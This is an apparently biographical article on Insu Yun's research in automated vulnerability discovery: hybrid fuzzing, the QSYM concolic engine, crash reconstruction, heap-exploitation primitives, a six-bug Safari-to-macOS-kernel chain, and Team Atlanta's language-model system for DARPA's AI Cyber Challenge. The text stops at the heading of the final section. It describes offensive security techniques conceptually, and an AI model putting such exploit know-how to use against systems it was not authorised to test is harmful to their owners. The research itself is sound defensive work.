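# Insu Yun: from systems security research at Georgia Tech to KAIST and Team Atlanta

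## Education and hacking contests, 2015–2020

Insu Yun (윤인수) is a South Korean computer security researcher who leads the Hacking Lab in the School of Electrical Engineering at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). He works on methods that let computers find security flaws in software and work out whether an attacker could use them. He began this work years before large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were of much use for it. He later helped build ATLANTIS, which combines language models with the older methods. In August 2025, Team Atlanta used it to win the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, according to KAIST's *Team Atlanta, with Professor Insu Yun’s Team, wins AIxCC Final*.

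Yun earned his bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematical science at KAIST in 2015 and his doctorate in computer science at Georgia Tech in 2020. Taesoo Kim advised his dissertation, *Concolic Execution Tailored for Hybrid Fuzzing*, which was approved on 18 November 2020. Kim, also a KAIST graduate, joined Georgia Tech in 2014 directly after his doctorate at MIT and later led Team Atlanta. In the acknowledgements, Yun thanks Yeongjin Jang as a mentor since his undergraduate days. Jang was a doctoral student at Georgia Tech when Yun arrived, and the two were teammates in both of the DEF CON victories that made Yun known as a hacker.

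### Guessing an input and solving for it

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to make the software do something its owner does not allow. An exploit is an input or program that turns a vulnerability into a working attack. In practice, many flaws merely crash a program, and only some give an attacker any control over it.

The simplest automatic way to look for flaws is fuzzing, which means running a program on very many automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing can be slow even on a program of two or three lines. *SAGE*, an article about a Microsoft testing tool of that name, gives the example of a program that reads a 32-bit number x, adds 3, and crashes if the result is 13. Of the 2^32 possible values of x, about 4.3 billion, only 10 causes the crash. At a thousand random guesses a second, a fuzzer would need about fifty days on average to find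 it.

Modern fuzzers do better than blind guessing because they record which parts of the code each input reaches and keep the inputs that reach something new. In a talk on his thesis, Yun illustrates the gain with a program that compares four bytes, one after another, with the letters H, A, R and D, and crashes if all four match. A blind guess again has a 1 in 2^32 chance of causing the crash. With coverage feedback, an input that starts with H gets past the first comparison, so the fuzzer keeps it and varies it further. At each step, the fuzzer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of changing the right byte out of four to the right value out of 256, so the whole word takes about four thousand tries. Coverage feedback doesn't help with the x + 3 program, because a single comparison covers all 32 bits and an input that is off by one reaches no more code than an input that is off by a billion.

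Symbolic execution calculates inputs instead of guessing them. It treats inputs as unknowns, collects the conditions along a path through the program, and solves them for an input that follows that path. Concolic execution (the word blends "concrete" and "symbolic") does the same while following one real run of the program. If the example program starts with x = 0, it computes 3, compares it with 13 and does not crash, and the concolic tool records the condition x + 3 ≠ 13. The tool then reverses the condition to x + 3 = 13 and passes it to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas. The solver returns x = 10, which crashes the program on the next run.

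The method also works on commercial code. In April 2007 Microsoft issued an emergency patch for a flaw in how Windows read animated cursor files. An outside researcher had reported the flaw, which extensive fuzzing at Microsoft had missed. SAGE was given an ordinary cursor file and no information about the format. It collected 341 conditions from its first run and produced a file that caused a crash after 7 hours 36 minutes and 7,706 test cases.

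People still fuzz partly because of path explosion. Every condition that depends on the input can split a program's path in two, so four independent tests allow 16 paths and 32 allow 2^32, the same 4.3 billion that the solver was supposed to avoid. Real programs contain far more tests. There are also conditions that the solver can't handle or that reach it in garbled form. The SAGE article attributes these problems to pointer manipulation, floating-point arithmetic and calls to outside libraries, among other things.

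The other reason is speed. Yun's dissertation found that these tools are slow even when they only keep track of formulas without solving them. Researchers generally attributed the slowness to path explosion and the time spent solving, and Yun says his finding ran against that common belief. He timed two widely used symbolic executors, KLEE and angr, on small checksum programs while they followed a single path and solved nothing. KLEE was around 3,000 times slower than the program running normally, and angr was more than 321,000 times slower.

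In hybrid fuzzing, a fuzzer runs most inputs at nearly full speed, and concolic execution handles the checks that random variation rarely satisfies. Driller, an early hybrid fuzzer, was tested on 126 programs and crashed six that neither technique could crash alone. The gain was real but modest, and the programs, taken from an earlier DARPA contest called the Cyber Grand Challenge, were only a few kilobytes in size. Yun's doctoral research focused on making hybrid fuzzing work on software that people actually use, as did QSYM, his best-known tool from those years.

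### DEF CON, 2015 and 2018

Alongside his research, Yun played capture the flag (CTF), a hacking contest in which players solve security problems to find secret strings, called flags, that earn points. The organisers prepare the vulnerable programs themselves. The best-known CTF takes place every August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. In its attack-and-defence final, each team runs its own copy of the same programs, breaks into its rivals' copies, and repairs its own before the rivals break in.

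Yun and Jang first won in 2015, after three attempts, with the team DEFKOR. According to Georgia Tech's *CS Student Duo Brings Victory in International Hacking Competition*, DEFKOR had 14 members, the rest of them from Korea University and private industry, and it beat Carnegie Mellon University's Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), the champion of the previous two years. LegitBS's *2015 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2015) lists fifteen teams, with DEFKOR at 23,949 and PPP at 19,896. The largest part of the margin came from one program, rxc, on which DEFKOR ended with 6,746 flags and PPP with 3,488.

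Jang ran the team's attack code and collected the flags, while Yun wrote patches to defend its programs. A team lost 14 flags when a rival broke into one of its programs and submitted the stolen token. It lost the same number when its program failed the organisers' availability check, so a hasty patch that closed the hole but broke the program was as damaging as a successful attack. Automated patching has the same problem, and Yun returned to it a decade later. For the win, he and Jang received DEF CON's Black Badge, which gives free entry for life.

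The second win, in August 2018, was closer. Kim's laboratory had formed its own team, r00timentary, in December 2016, and it met weekly to study new techniques. It qualified for the final in May 2018 and merged with DEFKOR under the name DEFKOR00t. Georgia Tech (2018) lists its members of the team as Kim, his doctoral students Yun, Wen Xu, Soyeon Park and Jinho Jung, the master's student Po-ning Tseng, and Jang, who had since become an assistant professor at Oregon State University. The final ran for three days with 24 teams. In Korea University's *Meet the champions of the 2018 DEFCON CTF 26* (2018), two of the Korean members recall that the organisers hid the scoreboard on the last day and handed out new problems in the evenings, which left the players little time to sleep.

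DEFKOR00t finished with 940 points and PPP with 914. The breakdown in Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2018* (2018) shows where the difference lay:

| Team | Attack | Defence | King of the Hill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFKOR00t | 400 | 377 | 164 | 940 |
| PPP | 314 | 400 | 200 | 914 |

DEFKOR00t won on attack, while PPP was better at defence and at King of the Hill, a separate game within the contest. This makes it hard to say how much the Georgia Tech half contributed, because the university said that half specialised in keeping the server secure, with automatic systems that managed attacks, looked for vulnerabilities, applied patches and analysed what other teams were sending. Jung gave much of the credit for the attack points to a DEFKOR player, Jung-hoon Lee, who had exploits ready before other teams had located the flaw. The Georgia Tech students' automatic systems were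 the kind of tool they built for research, now used in a live contest. Yun told the university that he competed "for fun" and that enjoying the games came before winning.

### Pwn2Own, 2020

In Pwn2Own, a contest that began in Vancouver in 2007, participants attack current commercial products through vulnerabilities that the makers do not yet know about. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend Micro, organises the contest. Gorenc (2020), in *Pwn2Own Returns to Vancouver for 2020*, announced targets that included the main web browsers, Windows 10, Adobe Reader and a Tesla Model 3. Vendors receive the details of every winning bug and have 90 days to fix it. Unlike CTF players, who have a few days to find a solution they know exists, Pwn2Own contestants may search for weeks in a product whose maker has been hunting for the same bugs.

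The March 2020 contest was the first to run online. Contestants sent in their exploits beforehand, and the organisers ran them during a live stream (NDTV, 2020). Yun entered with Yonghwi Jin and Jungwon Lim, two other doctoral students at Georgia Tech, and their attack opened the first day. It used six vulnerabilities to get from Apple's Safari browser to the macOS kernel, the part of the operating system that controls everything else on the machine. Childs (2020) reports in *Pwn2Own 2020* that the three obtained a command line with full administrator rights, then proved they had reached the kernel by switching off System Integrity Protection, a safeguard that restricts even administrators. They earned $70,000 and 7 points. A Safari attack that escaped the browser's sandbox without reaching the kernel would have earned $60,000, according to the prize list in MacRumors' *Pwn2Own Hacking Competition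 Returns in March* (2020).

According to his biography, Yun "won Pwn2Own 2020". His team did win in the sense that every successful entry at Pwn2Own wins its prize. The overall title, Master of Pwn, goes to whoever collects the most points, and in 2020 it went to Amat Cama and Richard Zhu, who compete as Fluoroacetate (Childs, 2020, *Pwn2Own Day Two*). They had 9 points from two entries. Yun's team of Georgia Tech students made one entry, the only one against a browser that year, and it earned the largest payout for any single target.

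The Georgia Tech attack chained six vulnerabilities together because a modern browser has several layers of protection, and a single flaw seldom defeats more than one or two of them. Web pages contain code from strangers, so the browser runs that code inside a sandbox, a confined process with very few rights over the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes over this process needs another flaw to escape the sandbox, and then another to gain the powers of the kernel. Each stage has other defences too. One scatters a program's code and data across unpredictable memory addresses, and another stops the processor from running data as if it were code. The chain started with a flaw in the component that translates a page's scripts into machine code, and a later step exploited a short delay between the system checking something and using it.

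The next year's contest prizes suggest how much the later steps in an attack are worth. In *Announcing Pwn2Own Vancouver 2021*, the Zero Day Initiative offered $50,000 for an attack on Chrome or Edge that stayed inside the sandbox and $150,000 for one that also escaped it or took over the Windows kernel.

The three students and Kim presented the attack at Black Hat USA, a security industry conference, on 6 August 2020. In *Compromising the macOS Kernel through Safari by Chaining Six Vulnerabilities*, Jin, Lim and colleagues (2020) describe it as a case study in how hard it is to protect systems as complicated as browsers and operating systems, and present a new technique for reliably exploiting the delay between check and use. According to their slides, they prepared for one month. The team found several bugs by fuzzing, the method on which its laboratory had published for years. None was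 exploitable, so the team had to use other methods to find the six that won the prize.

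## Doctoral research at Georgia Tech, 2015–2020

In his thesis talk, Yun describes an attack as a sequence from vulnerability to exploitation to the compromise of a system. Most of his doctoral papers deal with the first step, finding vulnerabilities automatically in large programs. Exact analysis of such programs is usually too slow to be useful, so Yun and his co-authors tended to accept an analysis that makes mistakes, as long as a fuzzer or a person could filter them out afterwards.

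### APISan

Large programs consist of components that call one another through application programming interfaces (APIs), and many bugs come from calling an API incorrectly. A tool that looks for such bugs needs a description of correct use, which developers seldom write in machine-readable form. In *APISan*, Yun, Min and colleagues (2016) proposed inferring correct use from existing code, assuming that most programmers use an API correctly. Yun is the first of the paper's six authors.

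One example comes from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A program allocates memory before generating a key, and most code in OpenSSL frees that memory if the next step fails. One function did not, and APISan reported it as a probable memory leak. The rule APISan had inferred applies only when the step fails, and earlier tools that compared code with the majority did not account for such conditions.

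APISan finds the conditions by symbolic execution. To avoid path explosion, it analyses each function on its own and goes through each loop only once. It treats a pattern as the rule when about 80% of uses follow it, and ranks the exceptions by how likely they are to be bugs. Yun and colleagues ran it on 92 million lines of code, including the Linux kernel, and found 76 previously unknown bugs, 69 of which the developers had confirmed by publication. One was a wrong check in the patch for an integer overflow that an earlier tool had found in a Linux file system. The wrong check had gone unnoticed for almost four years.

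APISan produces many false alarms. One of the authors spent two days on the 445 highest-ranked of 2,876 reports about unchecked return values in Linux, and found 54 new bugs, or about one in eight reports. Some of the false alarms came from code that was correct but unusual. For instance, most programs call the function strcmp to test whether two pieces of text are equal, so APISan flagged the few that use it to put text in alphabetical order. APISan also misses rules when it has too few examples to learn from. A manual check of OpenSSL found 187 pairs of functions that allocate and free memory, and APISan had recognised 37 of them.

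### Why concolic execution was slow

QSYM, the system at the centre of Yun's doctorate, was designed to speed up concolic execution. Yun is the paper's first author, followed by Sangho Lee, Meng Xu, Yeongjin Jang and Taesoo Kim. *QSYM* (2018) won a Distinguished Paper Award at the USENIX Security Symposium and later a Frontiers of Science Award at the first International Congress of Basic Science.

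The paper explains why KLEE and angr were so slow even when they had nothing to solve. To build its formulas, a concolic engine must model what each processor instruction does to an unknown value. Intel's 64-bit processors have 1,795 instructions, described in a 2,000-page manual. Engine builders avoided most of this work by first translating the program into an intermediate representation, a simpler instruction language that in KLEE's case has only 62 instructions.

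This made the engines easier to write but slower to run. In angr's language, one machine instruction becomes 4.69 instructions on average. The translation itself also takes time, so the engines store the results for reuse by basic block, a stretch of code that always runs from start to finish without a jump. As a result, if a single instruction in a block handles an unknown value, the engine emulates the whole block. Yun and colleagues found that in four common programs, only 30% of the instructions in such blocks needed symbolic treatment.

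### QSYM's design

QSYM does not use the intermediate representation. It uses Pin, an Intel tool that adds code to a running program. Most instructions run directly on the processor, and QSYM emulates only those that handle data derived from the input. Both kinds of execution happen in one process, so switching between them takes no longer than an ordinary function call. For example, the standard function memset fills a block of memory with one value. If only the size of the block depends on the input, QSYM emulates just two instructions at the start of the function, while a block-level engine has to emulate all the others as well, including some that are hard to model.

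This design mainly makes QSYM less general. Yun and his co-authors had to write a rule for each instruction by hand, so QSYM works only on Intel-type 64-bit processors and has no rules for floating-point arithmetic. When an instruction has no rule, part of the formula is missing. They checked whether QSYM was fast merely because it skipped difficult instructions. Of 126 test programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, 13 contained instructions that QSYM could not emulate. These instructions made up more than 1% of the total in only three programs, although in the worst case they made up a third.

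QSYM also abandons snapshots. A conventional engine saves the program's state at a branch, explores one side, and then restores that state to explore the other, which avoids repeating the slow emulation from the start. This helps much less in hybrid fuzzing, because the inputs are varied randomly and seldom follow the same path for long. Snapshots also disrupt the program's interaction with the operating system, because the engine copies and restores the program's state but not the operating system's. The engine therefore has to imitate the operating system, which it does imperfectly. Linux 2.6 had 337 system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, and angr supported 22 of them. Angr's imitation of mmap, which loads a file into memory, returned empty memory instead of the file's contents.

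QSYM runs the program from the start for each input and lets it make real system calls with concrete values. As a result, QSYM cannot track how a value that has passed through the kernel depends on the input, and some of the inputs it calculates do not send the program down the expected path. This does little harm in a hybrid fuzzer, because the fuzzer runs every new input anyway and discards those that reach no new code.

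QSYM relies on the same check for its boldest shortcut, optimistic solving. For example, suppose the file utility, which identifies file types, is given an input that starts with the letter A. The program first tests whether that byte is printable text. It is, so the engine records that the byte's value must lie between 32 and 126. The program later tests whether the byte is 127, the value that opens an ELF file, the standard format for Linux programs. No value meets both conditions, so a conventional engine stops there. But the second test does not depend on the outcome of the first, so an input that starts with 127 would pass the second test.

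When the full set of conditions has no solution, QSYM solves only the last one. That condition is usually simple, and an input that satisfies it at least passes the test at the branch in question. The engine gives up soundness, the guarantee that a calculated input will follow the intended path. On its own, it would produce many false results, but a fuzzer can check each one in a single quick run. When Yun and colleagues tried keeping more of the conditions, the engine generally took longer and found no more bugs.

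Before solving, QSYM sets aside conditions unrelated to the branch it is targeting, a method SAGE had already used. One test program, for example, asks for two user names and then a menu choice. To reach another menu item, QSYM changes only the choice, whereas Driller also solved for new names and filled them with meaningless bytes.

The last technique deals with repetitive code. Decompressing a file, for example, repeatedly runs the same few blocks and produces formulas too complex to solve. QSYM counts how often each block runs and adds conditions only when the count is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Applied strictly, this rule would discard too much, so QSYM counts several executions as one. It also keeps a separate count for each chain of function calls that leads to a block. Otherwise, text comparisons in one part of a program could cause QSYM to skip conditions from an unrelated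 comparison elsewhere.

Pruning sacrifices completeness, because QSYM may never build the condition that leads to a bug. The fuzzer can reject a bad input from QSYM, but if QSYM never produces the input that is needed, the fuzzer may reach the same path only by chance. In his thesis, Yun makes the same distinction, calling unsoundness acceptable in hybrid fuzzing and incompleteness potentially "troublesome". The case for pruning is that an engine stuck in a decompression routine misses even more. In a test with 19 input files for four programs, pruning cut the running time from 94.2 to 63.6 minutes and raised the share of newly covered code from 11.8% to 13.2%.

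### How well QSYM worked

Yun and colleagues combined QSYM with AFL, a popular fuzzer. To compare QSYM with Driller, they ran both concolic engines without their fuzzers on the 126 Cyber Grand Challenge programs, for five minutes per program, starting from an input known to trigger the bug. QSYM covered more new code in 104 programs and Driller in 18. When they gave Driller half an hour and kept QSYM at five minutes, QSYM still led in 98. Driller did better where many branches sat close together near the start of a program, because snapshots help in those cases.

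The second test was LAVA-M, four Linux utilities into which researchers had inserted hard-to-find bugs. QSYM ran for five hours on each. The figures for the other tools, including VUzzer, a fuzzer that analyses the program to guide its changes, come from earlier publications:

| Program | Inserted bugs | Ordinary fuzzer | Symbolic execution | VUzzer | QSYM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniq | 28 | 7 | 0 | 27 | 28 |
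| base64 | 44 | 7 | 9 | 17 | 44 |
| md5sum | 57 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| who | 2,136 | 0 | 18 | 50 | 1,238 |

In the paper's headline result, QSYM found 14 times as many bugs as VUzzer. Most of that difference comes from the program `who`, which contains the great majority of the inserted bugs. In the other three programs combined, QSYM found all 129 inserted bugs and VUzzer found 44, a ratio of about three to one. Inserted bugs of this kind also suit a solver because they tend to be triggered only when the input passes an exact comparison.

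QSYM's results on ordinary software were better evidence that the method worked beyond contest programs. It found 13 previously unknown bugs in eight programs, including the video software ffmpeg and the image library OpenJPEG. QSYM ran for three hours on one workstation, whereas OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, had tested such programs for months and generated 10 trillion inputs a day. Driller could not run five of the 11 programs that Yun and colleagues tried, because its imitation of the operating system was incomplete or wrong. On average, Driller produced fewer than ten test cases in half an hour, while QSYM produced hundreds.

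One of the 13 bugs was in the file utility. Its programmers had meant to check that a length was at least 4 and at most 20, but they wrote "or" instead of "and", so every length passed. To reach the faulty check, the program needed a valid ELF file containing a particular kind of note. None of the starting files was an ELF file, but QSYM built one by solving the program's checks. Someone else reported the same bug at about the same time using cppcheck, a tool that examines source code without running it. Ordinary fuzzing also found another of the bugs, in the network tool tcpdump, but QSYM found it three hours sooner.

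How much QSYM adds also depends on the fuzzer's starting files. For the image library libpng, Yun and colleagues started both QSYM and plain AFL with a file of 256 letter As. AFL barely got past the check for a valid image header. QSYM solved that check and covered more code than AFL did when AFL started with a fifth of the project's 141 sample images. QSYM's advantage was greatest with few or no good samples, but even with all 141, it produced a type of image data that none of them contained.

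### Hybridra and later concolic tools

The thesis adds a second system, Hybridra, for Linux kernel file systems, which organise data on a disk. They are harder targets than image libraries, partly because they have more code. The four that Yun tested, btrfs, ext4, f2fs and xfs, have on average 4.5 times as much code as the ordinary programs he compared them with. Their input is also an entire disk image, and checksums in it reveal any change made without updating them. Hybridra treats only the metadata, which describes how the disk is organised, as unknown, and then repairs the checksums using rules written for each file system.

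QSYM was too slow for this work. Because the kernel's source code is public, Hybridra can add the formula-making steps when the program is compiled instead of while it runs. Yun took this part from Kirenenko, an existing engine, and improved it. In a test with no unknown values in the input, to measure only overhead, Hybridra ran about 230 times faster than QSYM and 1.57 times faster than SymCC, a similar tool that Poeplau and Francillon published in 2020. SymCC could not perform concolic execution on these file systems, mostly because it doesn't support multithreaded programs.

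Hybridra also addresses the incompleteness that QSYM had accepted. It first reduces conditions to linear ones, which a solver can handle quickly. If these don't work, it tries QSYM's pruning, and finally the full set of conditions. It covered more code in all four file systems than Hydra, the fuzzer it builds on. In two weeks of testing it found ten bugs, four of them new, all in btrfs. Four of the ten came directly from concolic execution. The test had to use version 5.3 of the kernel although 5.8 was out, and some of the bugs had been fixed in between. Hybridra applies its solver only to disk images and varies the sequence of system calls randomly, because the effect of a call depends on those before it. Yun listed this problem first among the topics for future work.

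By then SymCC was faster than QSYM, by up to three orders of magnitude according to Yun, but unlike QSYM it needs a program's source code. SymCC also uses QSYM's solver component, according to the reading notes in *Proj THUDBFuzz Paper Reading*. Compiler-based and run-time methods are both useful, and *SymFusion* (Coppa, Yin and Demetrescu, 2022) later combined them.

Even with faster engines, it remained unclear whether hybrid fuzzing worked on large software. Two years after QSYM, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *EPfuzzer*, still described hybrid fuzzers as inefficient and hard to scale on complex programs. They proposed prioritizing the branches that are hardest to reach. Team Atlanta later used concolic execution in ATLANTIS.

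### REPT

Yun's other prize-winning paper of 2018, *REPT* (Cui, Ge and colleagues, 2018), presents a way to reconstruct the last part of a program's run before it crashed on a user's computer. Developers usually receive only a memory dump, a copy of the program's memory at the moment of the crash, which shows where the program ended up but not how it got there. Recording everything a program does would slow it down too much. REPT instead uses the dump and a record of which instructions ran. Intel processors can keep this record while slowing the program by less than 2%.

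The record contains no data values, so REPT has to work them out. Suppose a program sets register B, a storage slot in the processor, to 1, adds B to register A, and then resets B to 0. The dump shows A = 3 and B = 0. Working backwards, REPT can't recover the value B held before the reset, so it can't undo the addition. Working forwards from the first instruction, it finds that B was 1. A second backward pass then gives A = 2 before the addition. REPT repeats these passes until they recover no new values.

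Memory is harder to recover than registers because REPT may not know which address an instruction wrote to. REPT keeps the old values and corrects them if they later lead to a contradiction, since treating all of memory as unknown from that point would discard too much information. The programmer O'Callahan (2018), in *Comments on "REPT"*, thought the paper "pretty good" and drew attention to these optimistic assumptions. They resemble optimistic solving in QSYM, except that later steps of the analysis, rather than a fuzzer, expose the wrong guesses.

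In tests on 16 real bugs, REPT recovered 92% of values correctly on average, including the values needed to diagnose 14 of the bugs. Each analysis took less than 20 seconds. It failed on a Chrome bug in which the program rewrote its own code while running, and on a LibreOffice bug in which an endless loop filled the record and overwrote everything before it. A longer record would not solve the problem, because accuracy tends to fall as REPT goes further back. Microsoft built the recording part into Windows and deployed it on hundreds of millions of machines. Cui and colleagues report that REPT helped a developer find and fix, within minutes, an Edge browser bug that had gone unsolved for almost two years.

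The REPT paper received the Jay Lepreau Best Paper Award at OSDI, an operating systems conference. Its seven authors are listed alphabetically, so Yun's last place doesn't reflect his share of the work. The first author, Weidong Cui of Microsoft Research, mentored Yun there and later sat on his thesis committee. REPT originally handled only ordinary programs. *Reverse Debugging of Kernel Failures in Deployed Systems*, which Ge, Niu and Cui wrote without Yun, extended it to the Windows kernel in 2020.

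### ArcHeap

ArcHeap is about judging what an attacker could do with flaws, rather than finding them. It deals with heap allocators, the code that gives a program memory on request and takes it back. An allocator keeps its own records in memory, and a flaw in the program may let an attacker corrupt them. The attacker can then turn a modest error into a much stronger ability, such as writing to an address of their choice. Security researchers call such an ability an exploitation primitive. Because many programs use the same allocator, a technique that works against one may work against others. People had mostly discovered these techniques by hand, one allocator at a time.

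*Automatic Techniques to Systematically Discover New Heap Exploitation Primitives* (Yun, Kapil and Kim, 2020) presents ArcHeap, a tool that automates the search for these primitives. ArcHeap starts from a description of the features modern allocators share and the kinds of programming error that endanger them. It then tries many combinations of ordinary memory requests and attacker abilities, as a fuzzer does with inputs, but looks for useful primitives instead of crashes. It doesn't depend on the internal workings of any one allocator.

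ArcHeap found primitives even in DieHarder, an allocator designed for security. Yun and colleagues also applied it to successive versions of ptmalloc2, the standard allocator on most Linux systems, to study how its defences and the available primitives had changed. An allocator's developers can use the tool in the same way to check whether a new defence removes an attack or a redesign makes another possible.

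## KAIST and Team Atlanta, 2020–2025

Yun joined KAIST after his doctorate. His group, the Hacking Lab, was running by July 2021, when its news list begins with a paper on HardsHeap, a framework for evaluating secure heap allocators. In December 2025, Yun's homepage listed him as an untenured associate professor. KAIST's *Hacking Lab (윤인수 교수)* also lists him in the Graduate School of Information Security.

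The lab still works on fuzzing and operating systems, but it has added targets that Yun did not study at Georgia Tech, including baseband software, which handles a phone's radio connection to the mobile network. The Hacking Lab's *Insu Yun* page lists papers that compare this software with cellular standards and others that test it over the air. The lab has also studied the security programs that South Korean financial services make their customers install, and automated attacks on cryptocurrency exchanges. Lab members still attack commercial products. In 2023 Google paid the lab $67,000 for exploiting a Linux flaw, and in March 2024 a member won $145,000 at Pwn2Own with attacks on Chrome and Edge.

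### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US government health research agency. Each team had to build a cyber reasoning system (CRS), which finds, confirms and repairs vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge had given teams programs written for the contest, without the source code. For AIxCC, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source software written in C and Java. They also supplied harnesses, small programs that pass an input to one part of the software.

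In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the rules and results. They had the organisers' database and all seven finalists' code, but Taesoo Kim directed the study, and its authors include other members of Team Atlanta, members of two rival teams and staff of the company that organised the contest.

In the final, a CRS earned 1 to 2 points for a proof of vulnerability, meaning an input that makes the program crash or otherwise misbehave, and 3 to 6 points for a patch. It earned up to 1 point for judging correctly whether another tool's warning was real. It could also bundle a proof with the patch and the warning that concerned the same flaw, which earned up to 7 points if the match was right and lost up to 7 if it was wrong. The value of a proof or patch fell by half between the start of a task and its deadline. Wrong submissions reduced the score for the whole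 project. A system lost almost nothing if 90% of its submissions were right, 6% if half were, and 13% if 40% were.

These weights favoured repair over discovery, a change from the Cyber Grand Challenge. In that contest, according to Team Atlanta's August 2024 blog post, systems did best by keeping their programs available instead of fixing bugs. Many team members had taken part in it.

### The 2024 semifinal

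Team Atlanta began preparing for AIxCC in October 2023 but at first misjudged what it would require. The team expected the organisers to encourage language models and static analysis, which examines code without running it, and to move away from fuzzing. It set out to train models on past vulnerabilities and their fixes. The team returned to fuzzing after learning at the kick-off on 29 March 2024 that a CRS had to produce an input that triggers the bug, not just identify the faulty code.

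The organisers' example, a Linux flaw numbered CVE-2021-43267, shows how much the two tasks differ. The flaw was in TIPC, a protocol for messages between computers in a cluster. A message that carries an encryption key has separate fields for the message size and the key length. Linux reserved memory according to the message size and copied the key according to the key length, without checking that the two agreed. If a sender gave too large a key length, the copy ran past the end of the reserved memory. A researcher had found the flaw by searching the source code. To trigger it, a CRS also had to set up TIPC and construct a message with the right mismatch.

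The Linux developers had fixed the flaw by checking that the message is large enough to hold a valid key and that the stated lengths match. Team Atlanta reports that its system eventually found the bug and generated a correct patch. The team had put most of its engineering effort into Linux, but in the semifinal none of the competing systems seems to have worked properly on the kernel.

The semifinal took place in Las Vegas in August 2024. According to KAIST's *Professor Yun Insu's Lab (as a Part of Team Atlanta) Advances* (2024), seven of 39 participating teams advanced, though Zhang and colleagues count 42 entrants. Each finalist received $2 million, according to The Record's *DARPA awards $14 million to semifinal winners of AI code review competition*. All the systems together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). They also found one unplanted bug in the database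 program SQLite3, which KAIST credits to Team Atlanta's system.

One of the team's patches prevented the crash and passed the tests the organisers had supplied, but failed the organisers' private tests. In the same blog post, the team wrote that its baseline system was running and that it could now explore adding language models. It had built some language-model components earlier, but changes to the contest format had made many of them unnecessary.

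### How ATLANTIS finds a flaw

By the final, language models were used in nearly every stage. In *ATLANTIS*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) describe a system that starts a separate manager for each software project. The manager compiles the project, gives it a share of the remaining computing and language-model budgets, and launches the components that search for bugs. If the work on one project fails, work on the others continues.

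Atlantis-Multilang searches for bugs in every C and Java project, alongside Atlantis-C for C projects and Atlantis-Java for Java projects. The components use different methods on the same code and exchange promising inputs.

Atlantis-C runs several fuzzers because each works better on some programs than others. Its fastest, a custom fuzzer built with the LibAFL toolkit, is also its most fragile. Atlantis-C works in 20-minute periods, and if the LibAFL fuzzer breaks down more than ten times in one period, AFL++ replaces it. If AFL++ fails too, Atlantis-C switches to libFuzzer, which is slower but is the engine the projects were designed for.

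Language models help these fuzzers in three ways:

- Before the search starts, a model reads the harness and works out what kind of input it expects. It then chooses starting files from a collection that the team had gathered from more than 400 open-source projects.
- A model writes short Python programs that generate test inputs in the right format. The programs then run continuously, so the system pays for one analysis and gets a stream of inputs.
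- When a fuzzer has found nothing new for two minutes, a model receives a recent input with a record of how the program handled it, including the values of variables in the deepest function reached. It then suggests changes that might take the program further.

Some tasks concerned only a recent change to the code. For these, Atlantis-C tried not to spend time on harnesses that could not reach the change. It compiled each harness with and without the change, using settings that remove unused code. If the two results were identical, the change did not affect that harness, and Atlantis-C stopped fuzzing it.

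Java programs rarely have the memory errors that are common in C. Their vulnerabilities more often come from passing an attacker's data to a dangerous operation, such as one that runs a system command. Atlantis-Java therefore lists these operations, looks for inputs that reach them, and tries to turn those inputs into attacks.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a back door that the semifinal organisers had planted in Jenkins, a program that automates software builds. To reach the dangerous operation, a request must contain a header named "x-evil-backdoor" whose value has the same SHA-256 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, as the phrase "breakin the law". The input must then make Jenkins run a command named "jazze", which the detector recognises as a successful attack. A fuzzer has almost no chance of guessing the phrase, and a constraint solver can't work backwards from the hash,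 but a language model can read the phrase in the source code.

Atlantis-Multilang handles both languages. It has six modules for generating inputs. One describes an input format as a grammar, and another is a group of language-model agents that look for suspicious code and write inputs to trigger it. In the final, Atlantis-Multilang produced 84 of the 118 proofs that passed the organisers' automatic check. Atlantis-C produced 18 and Atlantis-Java 15, and the origin of one is unknown. The logs behind these figures are incomplete, and later checks rejected some of the proofs as duplicates or errors.

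ATLANTIS was the only finalist to use concolic execution, the subject of Yun's dissertation. It used an engine based on SymCC for C, and the team wrote a new one for Java. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method contributed only 1.7% of the system's results. Language models had taken over some of the work. Zhang and colleagues found that the finalists' systems could construct inputs that survived URL encoding, text-pattern checks or decompression, and attribute this largely to language models. But no team found a flaw in the file-transfer program curl that lay behind a combination of AES encryption and Base64 encoding, apparently because the models' small errors accumulate over several exact steps.

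### From crash to patch

When a component reports a crash, the manager runs the input again in a copy of the organisers' environment. It accepts three outcomes: an alarm from a sanitizer (a checker built into the program to detect illegal operations), a timeout, or memory exhaustion. If the task concerns a recent change, the manager also runs the input on the older version. A crash there means the flaw is not new, so it earns nothing.

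The manager then compares the chain of function calls that led to the crash with those of earlier crashes. Fuzzers often trigger one bug in hundreds of ways, and repairing each crash separately would waste money and incur penalties for duplicate patches. Only crashes that look new go to the patching component.

This component contains eight agents because the team assumed that different designs would succeed on different bugs. Some follow a fixed sequence of steps, while others choose which code to read next. Two are existing open-source coding agents, Aider and SWE-Agent. The team also trained its own model to retrieve the relevant parts of a large program.

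An agent studies the crash, proposes a change to the source code, and rebuilds the program. The original input must no longer cause the crash, and the project's own tests must still pass. If a check fails, the agent uses the error to try again. ATLANTIS stops when one of the agents has a valid patch. Before submitting the patch, it tests it against other crashing inputs, since one patch may fix several crashes.

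A patch can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues ran MultiRetrieval, one of the eight agents, on the final's flaws and gave it an input that triggered each one. Its patches for 57 flaws passed the automatic checks, but two experts rejected 26 of them. Some only limited how many times an endless loop could repeat, without fixing the mistake that made it endless. The complete system did better in the contest, where 83.8% of its patches were correct, but about one in six would still have misled a maintainer who trusted the tests.

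### The final

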